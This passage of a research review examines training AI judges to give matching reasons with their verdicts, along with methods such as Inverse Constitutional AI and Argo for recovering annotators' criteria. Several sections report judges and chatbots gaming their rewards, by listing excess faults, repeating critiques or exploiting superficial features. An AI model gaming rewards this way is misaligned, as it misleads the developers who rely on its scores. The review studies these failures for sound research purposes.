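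But adding more reasons at the end of the list never lowers the average precision, and Wang and colleagues didn't limit the length of the list during training. A judge could therefore raise its score by listing as many faults as possible. In RightDiff, Chen and colleagues prevent this by counting only as many of the judge's claims as there are reference reasons. When they removed this limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

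### Why reasons alone weren't enough

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A judge trained this way could correctly list three faults in Response A and then pick A, because its reward didn't depend on the verdict.

There are several ways to combine the two. In this example, Q is the quality of the reasons from 0 to 1, and the bonus for good reasons is half of Q:

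| Judgment | Verdict only: V | Product: V · Q | Bonus: V · (1 + Q/2) | Sum: V + Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, Q = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right verdict, Q = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, Q = 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them gives the judge credit for good reasons even when its verdict is wrong. When Chen and colleagues added them, accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 77.7% to 75.8%, and spurious correctness rose from 4.6% to 9.8%.

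The product has a different weakness. A correct verdict with no matching reason scores zero, just like a wrong verdict. A judge that reaches the correct verdict but names only a real fault that the annotators missed therefore gets no reward. With the bonus, it would still get the reward for a correct verdict.

In the natural-language-feedback study's method, RM-NLHF, a judge that reaches the right verdict earns a bonus if its main arguments overlap enough with those of a human critique (an F1 score above 0.5). The scores listed for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way average 63.4% across seven benchmarks, though the paper reports an average of 64.8%. The average fell to 62.8% when wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, and to 61.6% with no bonus. In this test, adding the bonus helped more than restricting it to correct verdicts.

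### How much the reasons improved

Both remedies reversed the effect of label-only training. The same is true of RightDiff, which also multiplies the two rewards:

| Study and measure | Before | Label-only reward | Reward for label and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
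| Lai and colleagues, 14B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

The creative-writing result best shows whether the judge learned something general, because different annotators wrote the reasons and the judge hadn't trained on them. Rationale consistency rose by only 0.014 over the untrained judge, compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. The judge may have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention, or which faults matter in code and factual answers. Both the annotators and the subject changed, so this result can't separate the two explanations.

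One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, probably in part because GPT-5's editing left little praise in the references to match. A judge trained on these edited references would stop praising responses even if the annotators often praised them.

### Effects on the models these judges train

Lai and colleagues used their judges to train a chatbot, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, a judge compared the chatbot's response with one from another model. The chatbot received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its response exceeded a length limit, set at 40% to 60% longer than the other model's response.

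Lai and colleagues first compared two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on all three benchmarks. The chatbot's reward rose steadily with both judges. Its average score on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, whose reasons matched the references less often. They conclude that the chatbot learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded. This is plausible, but the judges also differ in size and training, so the difference in their reasons may not explain the collapse.

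The comparison between R-Align and label-only training is better controlled because only the judge's reward differs. The table gives the chatbot's average score on eight benchmarks and its scores on two of them. Arena-Hard covers difficult user requests, and IFBench tests whether the chatbot follows precise instructions, which a program can check.

| Judge that trained the chatbot | Average | Arena-Hard | IFBench |
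|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.1 | 46.6 | 35.0 |
| 8B, label-only | 57.6 | 53.1 | 30.3 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 59.5 | 26.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 59.1 | 51.0 | 29.6 |
| 14B, label-only | 59.4 | 55.9 | 31.6 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 60.2 | 31.6 |

R-Align has the highest average score at both sizes. Training the 14B judge on labels alone barely improved the chatbot it trained, and doing the same with the 8B judge made its chatbot slightly worse. But training with the 8B R-Align judge lowered the chatbot's IFBench score from 32.0 to 26.9. The judge apparently rewarded responses that read well in conversation even when they broke exact instructions. At 14B, about two-thirds of R-Align's advantage came from three general conversation benchmarks. Lai and colleagues give no margins of error, so the differences of about two points between averages are only suggestive.

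In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a chatbot trained with the label-only judge scored 62.0% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, and one trained with the combined reward scored 69.1%. The margins of error are under two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gain on hard technical prompts was smaller, from 19.1% to 21.2%, and the margins of error overlap.

Creative writing improved most, even though the judge's reasons for creative writing had hardly improved. One chatbot learned from the label-only judge, whose consistency on creative writing had fallen to 0.168, and the other learned from the combined-reward judge, which scored 0.253. The combined reward may have helped mainly by preventing that decline.

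Language models grade Arena-Hard, and the choice of grader can change the size of a gain considerably. The natural-language-feedback study compared chatbots trained with its two judges. The chatbot trained with the RM-NLHF judge won by 57.7% to 34.4% when Gemini 3 Pro was the grader, but by only 49.5% to 44.0% when Qwen3-Max was.

### Does fidelity predict how useful a judge will be?

Lai and colleagues argue that fidelity, the share of all pairs on which both verdict and rationale are right, predicts how well a judge will train a chatbot. Across their judges, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated with the chatbot's average score at 0.947, compared with only 0.366 for accuracy.

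These figures rest on very few judges. The paper lists chatbot scores for the six judges in the table above and plots the result for RRM-32B. Adding RRM-32B to the six with a chatbot average of about 54.8 reproduces both correlations. Leaving it out gives a different picture:

| Correlation with the chatbot's average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judges | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
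| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, all judges | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Much of the contrast comes from one judge with good accuracy, low fidelity and a poor result. Without that judge, fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks, but six judges are too few to distinguish 0.90 from 0.81 reliably. The six also come from two starting models, and the researchers trained two of them to score well on fidelity. A stronger test would use several dozen judges from different developers and predict the results before training any chatbots.

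### Rewarding similarity to human critiques

RM-NLHF and the reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* both use human comments as references. An alternative is to ask a model directly whether a critique is sound. The RM-NLHF study tested both approaches on 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73.5% of the time when asked directly, and 91.8% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique. The sample is small, but the result supports collecting human reasons.

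Human critiques are scarce, however, and using them to reward the judge on only some of the data can backfire. When RM-NLHF gave the bonus on half of the pairs and rewarded only the verdict on the rest, the judge did worse than when it was rewarded only for the verdict on every pair. RM-NLHF solved this by training a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques. It had to keep updating this model because the predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

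The judge also exploited the reward. When the reward measured only how many human arguments the judge recovered, the judge wrote far too many critiques. With a reward that penalised extra arguments, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same critique. The developers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, is the closest thing to an independent test of these methods. It retrained the same two starting models with each reward and tested the resulting judges on seven benchmarks. It then used the Gemma judges to train a small chatbot and measured the chatbot's creative writing on Arena-Hard.

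| Reward | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge | Chatbot's creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| Verdict × average precision | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 21.4 |

The two earlier methods had almost no advantage over label-only training here. The comparison is unfair to the product reward, which needs human critiques and could use only a fifth of the pairs. It nearly matched the label-only judges with much less data, which could count in its favour. RM-NLHF used all the pairs and still gained almost nothing. EnGRICH's developers set up the competing methods themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

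EnGRICH instead writes a list of key points for each pair, and a second model compares the list with the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). A critique that matches two of four key points scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67 if it omits the other two and 4/8 = 0.5 if it gets them wrong. The judge receives half of this score as a bonus when its verdict is right. If all of its attempts at a pair fail, the judge is shown the points that one attempt missed, but not the label, and tries again.

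With the bonus, 17.1% of correct verdicts had critiques that matched the human comments poorly. Without it, 25.8% did. This is good evidence that rewarding a judge for its reasons can bring its critiques closer to what annotators wrote, although GPT-5.5 did the matching and the comments again came from HelpSteer3.

### Whose reasons the judge learns

Rewarding a judge for matching a reference rationale moves the judge towards whoever wrote the reference. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, annotators wrote the references and GPT-5 edited them. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of them, and it had annotators' comments only for the HelpSteer3 training pairs.

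Suppose an annotator chose Response A for its warmth, and Gemini, knowing only that A won, wrote that A was better organised. R-Align would give a judge that picks A a reward of 1 if it cites organisation and 0 if it cites warmth, whereas label-only training would reward it in both cases. On this pair, R-Align, which is meant to correct bad reasons, trains the judge not to use the annotator's reason. The problem is probably rarer for mathematics and code, where the losing response often contains an error that any careful reader would cite.

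EnGRICH has a similar gap. Its key points start from human critiques, but most of its training pairs have no human critique. For those pairs, the model that writes the key points learns only to score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Like a consistency filter, this training checks the key points against the label, not against anyone's reasons. EnGRICH acknowledges in its appendix that neither this training nor the fixed scoring model guarantees alignment with people.

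Better benchmark scores don't show whether the judge learned the annotators' criteria either. With the combined reward, the larger judge in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* improved from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which contains responses with deliberately inserted errors, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These gains show that the judge identifies the better response more often, but it could do so simply because it became better at finding mistakes.

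For a more direct test, researchers could train one judge on comments from some HelpSteer3 annotators and another on Gemini's rationales for the same labels, then score both against other annotators' unedited comments on new pairs. If both judges matched those comments equally well, it would matter much less whether humans or Gemini wrote the references.

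## Recovering the criteria from the labels themselves

A generator that explains one label at a time can cite a different criterion for every pair, so it can justify almost any set of labels. Finding a short list of criteria that reproduces many labels is harder. If five criteria predict people's choices on new pairs, the criteria describe a real pattern in the labels, though not necessarily the reasons behind it.

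### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution), and a model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgments and look for a constitution that reproduces them:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
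2. The system converts the principles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes near-duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. The system drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.

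The model still has the label when it proposes a principle, but the principle must then predict the labels on other pairs. A consistency filter, by contrast, tests a rationale only on the pair it explains.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. They built constitutions from 65 pairs and had GPT-4o use them to judge another 65. As a control, they reversed all the labels and repeated the process.

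| GPT-4o as judge | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without a constitution | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| With a constitution built from those labels | 68.5% | 66.4% |

On the real labels, the constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse. GPT-4o already agreed with most of those labels, so this result alone can't show whether the principles contributed anything. The reversed labels show that they did, but a constitution could do well there just by getting the judge to pick the worse response. Reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would score 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few odd principles may give the model an "opposite persona" that also affects pairs the principles don't cover.

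They also ran a test with known criteria, using 30 pairs they made from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 86.7% of these labels with a constitution and 37.8% without one, and the constitutions often closely matched the rules. The test was easy because each rule had its own ten pairs and the researchers used the same pairs to build and test the constitutions.

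Replacing the testing and filtering with a random selection of proposed principles reduced agreement from 86.7% to 51.7% on these pairs, and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed human labels. Evidently, many principles that plausibly explained one choice did not help predict others.

### A list of criteria is not yet a rule

A constitution, like a rubric that doesn't rank its criteria, leaves the judge to settle conflicts between principles. If Response A is more accurate and Response B is briefer and friendlier, a judge who goes by the majority of principles picks B, but one who puts accuracy first picks A.

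Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying a constitution to preference data, using three datasets and six models. A language model that read the whole constitution matched 64.5% of the human labels, and a simple majority vote of the same principles matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the methods to 78.4%.

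The models also applied individual principles differently. When two models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed 72% to 73% of the time on which response it favoured. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time. Some of a constitution's success may therefore come from the judge's own preferences. Clifford and colleagues also found that different models can extract quite different principles from the same labels and reproduce those labels about equally well.

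### Argo: finding a reward model's criteria

Researchers can also search for the criteria of a reward model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Argo, an OpenAI method that trains a language model to write rubrics. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the rubric scores higher the closer the judge's probabilities are to the reward model's, as measured by KL divergence. If the reward model gives Response A a 0.90 chance of winning, a rubric that leads the judge to 0.85 has a divergence of 0.01, and one that leads it to 0.60 has a divergence of 0.23.

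The team applied Argo to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A top-scoring rubric for the ordinary users' model put concrete deliverables such as code and lists above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured confident answers that accepted the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model gave more weight to accuracy, penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email, and favoured refusals under 60 words. The two groups had judged different prompts and responses, so the differences between the rubrics may only partly reflect differences between the people.

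In another test, a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked gave a higher score to an attractive page with broken buttons than to a less attractive one. The raters were comparing appearance and may never have clicked on anything, so this doesn't show that they thought working buttons were unimportant.

Rubrics trained to match the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on those users' labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model is easier to imitate because it smooths out inconsistent human choices. But their main accuracy measure is agreement with the reward model, not with people. If a reward model matched people on 75% of pairs and a rubric matched the reward model on 76%, the rubric would match people on only about 63%, assuming their errors were unrelated (0.75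 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.24).

### What people reward that a rubric might not list

A statistical approach is to measure how the two responses in each pair differ, then estimate which differences predict the choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this without choosing the features in advance. They train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to summarise the difference between two responses using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then describes each feature in words after reading pairs in which it is strong. Finally, the researchers estimate each feature's effect with this formula:

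P(A wins) = σ(α + β · feature + γ · length difference)

A positive β means that responses with more of the feature win more often than their length alone would predict. These are some of the results from the seven datasets they studied:

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
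| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Few developers would put most of these in a rubric. On LMArena, users often voted for unsafe responses over correct refusals of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss on other tests. In this case, an accurate account of what people rewarded was useful because the developer could use it to identify what not to teach.

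The sustainability result shows how a reward model can learn a criterion that differs from the one its annotators used. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

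Findeis and colleagues found similar patterns when they tested candidate principles on about 13,000 pairs. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% to 58% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Presumably nobody wanted an overly long answer. People may have liked the extra detail, and the model applying the principle may simply have picked the longer response.

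Movva and colleagues also compared their features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 pairs. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, versus 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice, but weaker evidence about what caused their choices, because any explanation that describes how the responses differ has a good chance of matching.

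### Features of correct answers

Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because their representation of the text probably doesn't capture correctness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) studied only such questions, taking 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 reasoning questions from MT Bench, a test of chatbots in conversation. Language models scored each answer on 12 attributes. The researchers then trained a model to predict people's choices from the scores, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the scores that contributed to it.

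Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of people's choices. The study defines plausibility as whether an answer sounds right, whether or not it is true. With GPT-4o's scores, plausibility was a better predictor than correctness on both datasets, which could mean that people favour convincing answers even when they are wrong.

The results depended on which model scored the answers. On MT Bench, conciseness counted against an answer when GPT-4o scored it and in its favour when Gemini did, even though the human choices were the same. When the three lead researchers scored a sample themselves, plausibility wasn't among the top five predictors on MT Bench. Li and colleagues recommend using several judges for this reason.

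Researchers have used similar methods to compare people's criteria with models'. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) reports that language models prioritize some factors differently from people, and that they match people more closely when judging text than when writing it. People and models may also combine the same criteria differently. In a case study of conference reviews, *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that human reviewers' overall scores rose almost linearly with their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, while a language model's followed a curve. The paper notes that this comparison is too limited for firm conclusions.

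### Criteria that labels can't separate

A label is evidence about a criterion only if the two responses differ on it. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in 58.7% of MultiPref comparisons, one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The longer response won about 73% of those comparisons (odds of 2.7 to 1). When only one response had formatting such as headings, it won at almost the same rate. Longer responses are often formatted too, so both figures may count some of the same wins.

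When two features nearly always occur together, a regression may give most of the weight to whichever predicts slightly better. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) warns of this in a study of language models' own choices, where many features were strongly correlated.

In one case study, Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why PRISM annotators from one region liked the model Mistral-7b, so they built a constitution from 30 pairs in which those annotators had chosen its response. GPT-4o matched 77.2% of the choices with the constitution and 58.3% without it, and the principles suggested that the group liked concise answers. But Mistral-7b had written every chosen response, so any of its habits would have predicted the labels, and the annotators could have chosen its responses for their tone rather than their concision.

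### When the average describes nobody

People with opposite preferences can produce an average that neither of them holds. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of a model that learns to serve lukewarm coffee to two people who both dislike it. The same thing can happen with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose each person gives these rewards to three drinks:

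| Drink | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | 3 | 0 |
| Lukewarm coffee | 2 | 2 |
| Iced coffee | 0 | 3 |

Person 1 picks lukewarm coffee over hot 27% of the time, and Person 2 does so 88% of the time. In their combined labels, lukewarm beats hot about 57% of the time and iced just as often. A reward model trained on those labels would rank lukewarm first, although it is neither person's first choice.

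People can also agree about how two responses differ but disagree about which is better. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges said that Response A was more qualified and Response B was more direct. Two preferred A and five preferred B. A rationale that praised B's directness would match how all seven judges described the responses but could explain at most five of their choices.

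Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between annotators in Community Alignment. Annotators disagreed most about formatting. On average they strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A rationale based on a preference for lists would often be wrong about those annotators.

Findeis and colleagues built constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, chosen because their preferences differed. Each user's own constitution reproduced 93% to 94% of their choices, while the other user's reproduced 80% to 83%. These figures probably exaggerate how well the method captures a person's preferences, because the researchers fitted three principles to only nine or twelve choices and tested them on those same choices.

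### Rationales for individual annotators

A generator could instead learn to write the reasons a particular annotator would give. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) tried this in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, with a different kind of label. Four annotators had read pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied, contradicted or left open the second, and explained each decision in a sentence. The researchers trained a model to predict each annotator's labels and explanations from the text, the annotator's identity and details such as age and nationality.

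In the better of two versions, the generated explanations averaged 53.4 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the annotator's own. Averages for individual annotators ranged from 45.8 to 59.6. Label prediction improved from 70.5 for an earlier model without explanations to 93.9. But the part of the model that predicts labels stayed fixed while the explainer trained, so it isn't clear that learning the explanations caused the improvement.

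Sarumi and colleagues could test how personal these rationales are by scoring each one against the explanations that the other three annotators gave for the same label. If those scores were as high as the scores against the annotator's own explanations, the model would have learned what people generally say about such sentences and not how one person reasons.

### Tests that could separate the criteria

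Researchers can edit one quality of a response and leave the rest alone, as in the earlier proposal to correct only a wrong date. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this method to test preference models. A language model rewrites a response to have more of one quality, such as jargon, while keeping its length roughly the same. People and preference models then compare the two versions. The study measures how often a preference model favours the rewritten version and how often it disagrees with the human majority.

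A similar experiment could test the reasons behind existing labels. Take the earlier example in which every winner was both more accurate and briefer. A developer could lengthen the winners to match the losers without changing any facts, then ask the same annotators to choose again. The weights that were indistinguishable on the original pairs would now predict different results:

| Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Winner's chance in the original pair | Its chance after lengthening |
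|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

About 100 judgments would usually be enough to tell 88% from 73%. The original annotators should make them, because new ones might use different criteria. They should also see some unedited pairs again, since people sometimes change their choices for no clear reason. The edits need checking because padding a response could also make it less clear. This experiment is a proposal. The people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* judged responses written for the study, so their choices don't explain anyone's earlier labels.

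Another test is to build the criteria from some annotators' labels and try them on others. Movva and colleagues did something close to this by fitting a shared rule to annotators who had labelled few conversations and testing it on those who had labelled many. Adding a personal weight for paragraphs or lists, learned from 16 of a person's conversations, improved predictions on that person's remaining conversations by about 1.1%. The gain was statistically significant but small, so most differences between these annotators must involve other features or be hard to predict. A proposed extension is to hold out whole groups, such as experts or people from one country, to see whether the recovered criteria also apply to them.

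Developers can also ask annotators to give reasons when they choose between responses. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, illustrate why this is useful with a HelpSteer2 prompt, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely asked what the user meant, and the preferred one was longer and quoted the unknown words. A model might infer that the annotators wanted more detail. In their written reasons, however, the annotators criticised the other response as snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

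Bell and colleagues adapted Inverse Constitutional AI to take its principles from these written reasons. Of 51 people who compared the new constitution with one built from labels alone, 41 preferred the new one for personal use. But half of the new constitution's principles came from a separate survey about how AI should behave. Many participants praised its attention to safety, ethics and fairness, which HelpSteer2's annotators rarely mentioned, so the survey may explain more of the preference than the written reasons do. A fairer test would build both constitutions from the same HelpSteer2 pairs, one with the reasons and one without, and compare how well each predicts other annotators' choices and reasons.

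Written reasons can have the problems that choice blindness revealed, so developers could ask narrower questions. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* has people compare two options on individual features as well as overall. In its example, someone choosing between mushrooms mentions colour and shape, which suggests that weight doesn't matter to them. For chatbot responses, an annotator could say which response is more accurate, which is briefer and which is better overall. Repeating this with edited pairs would show whether the qualities people say matter change their choices.
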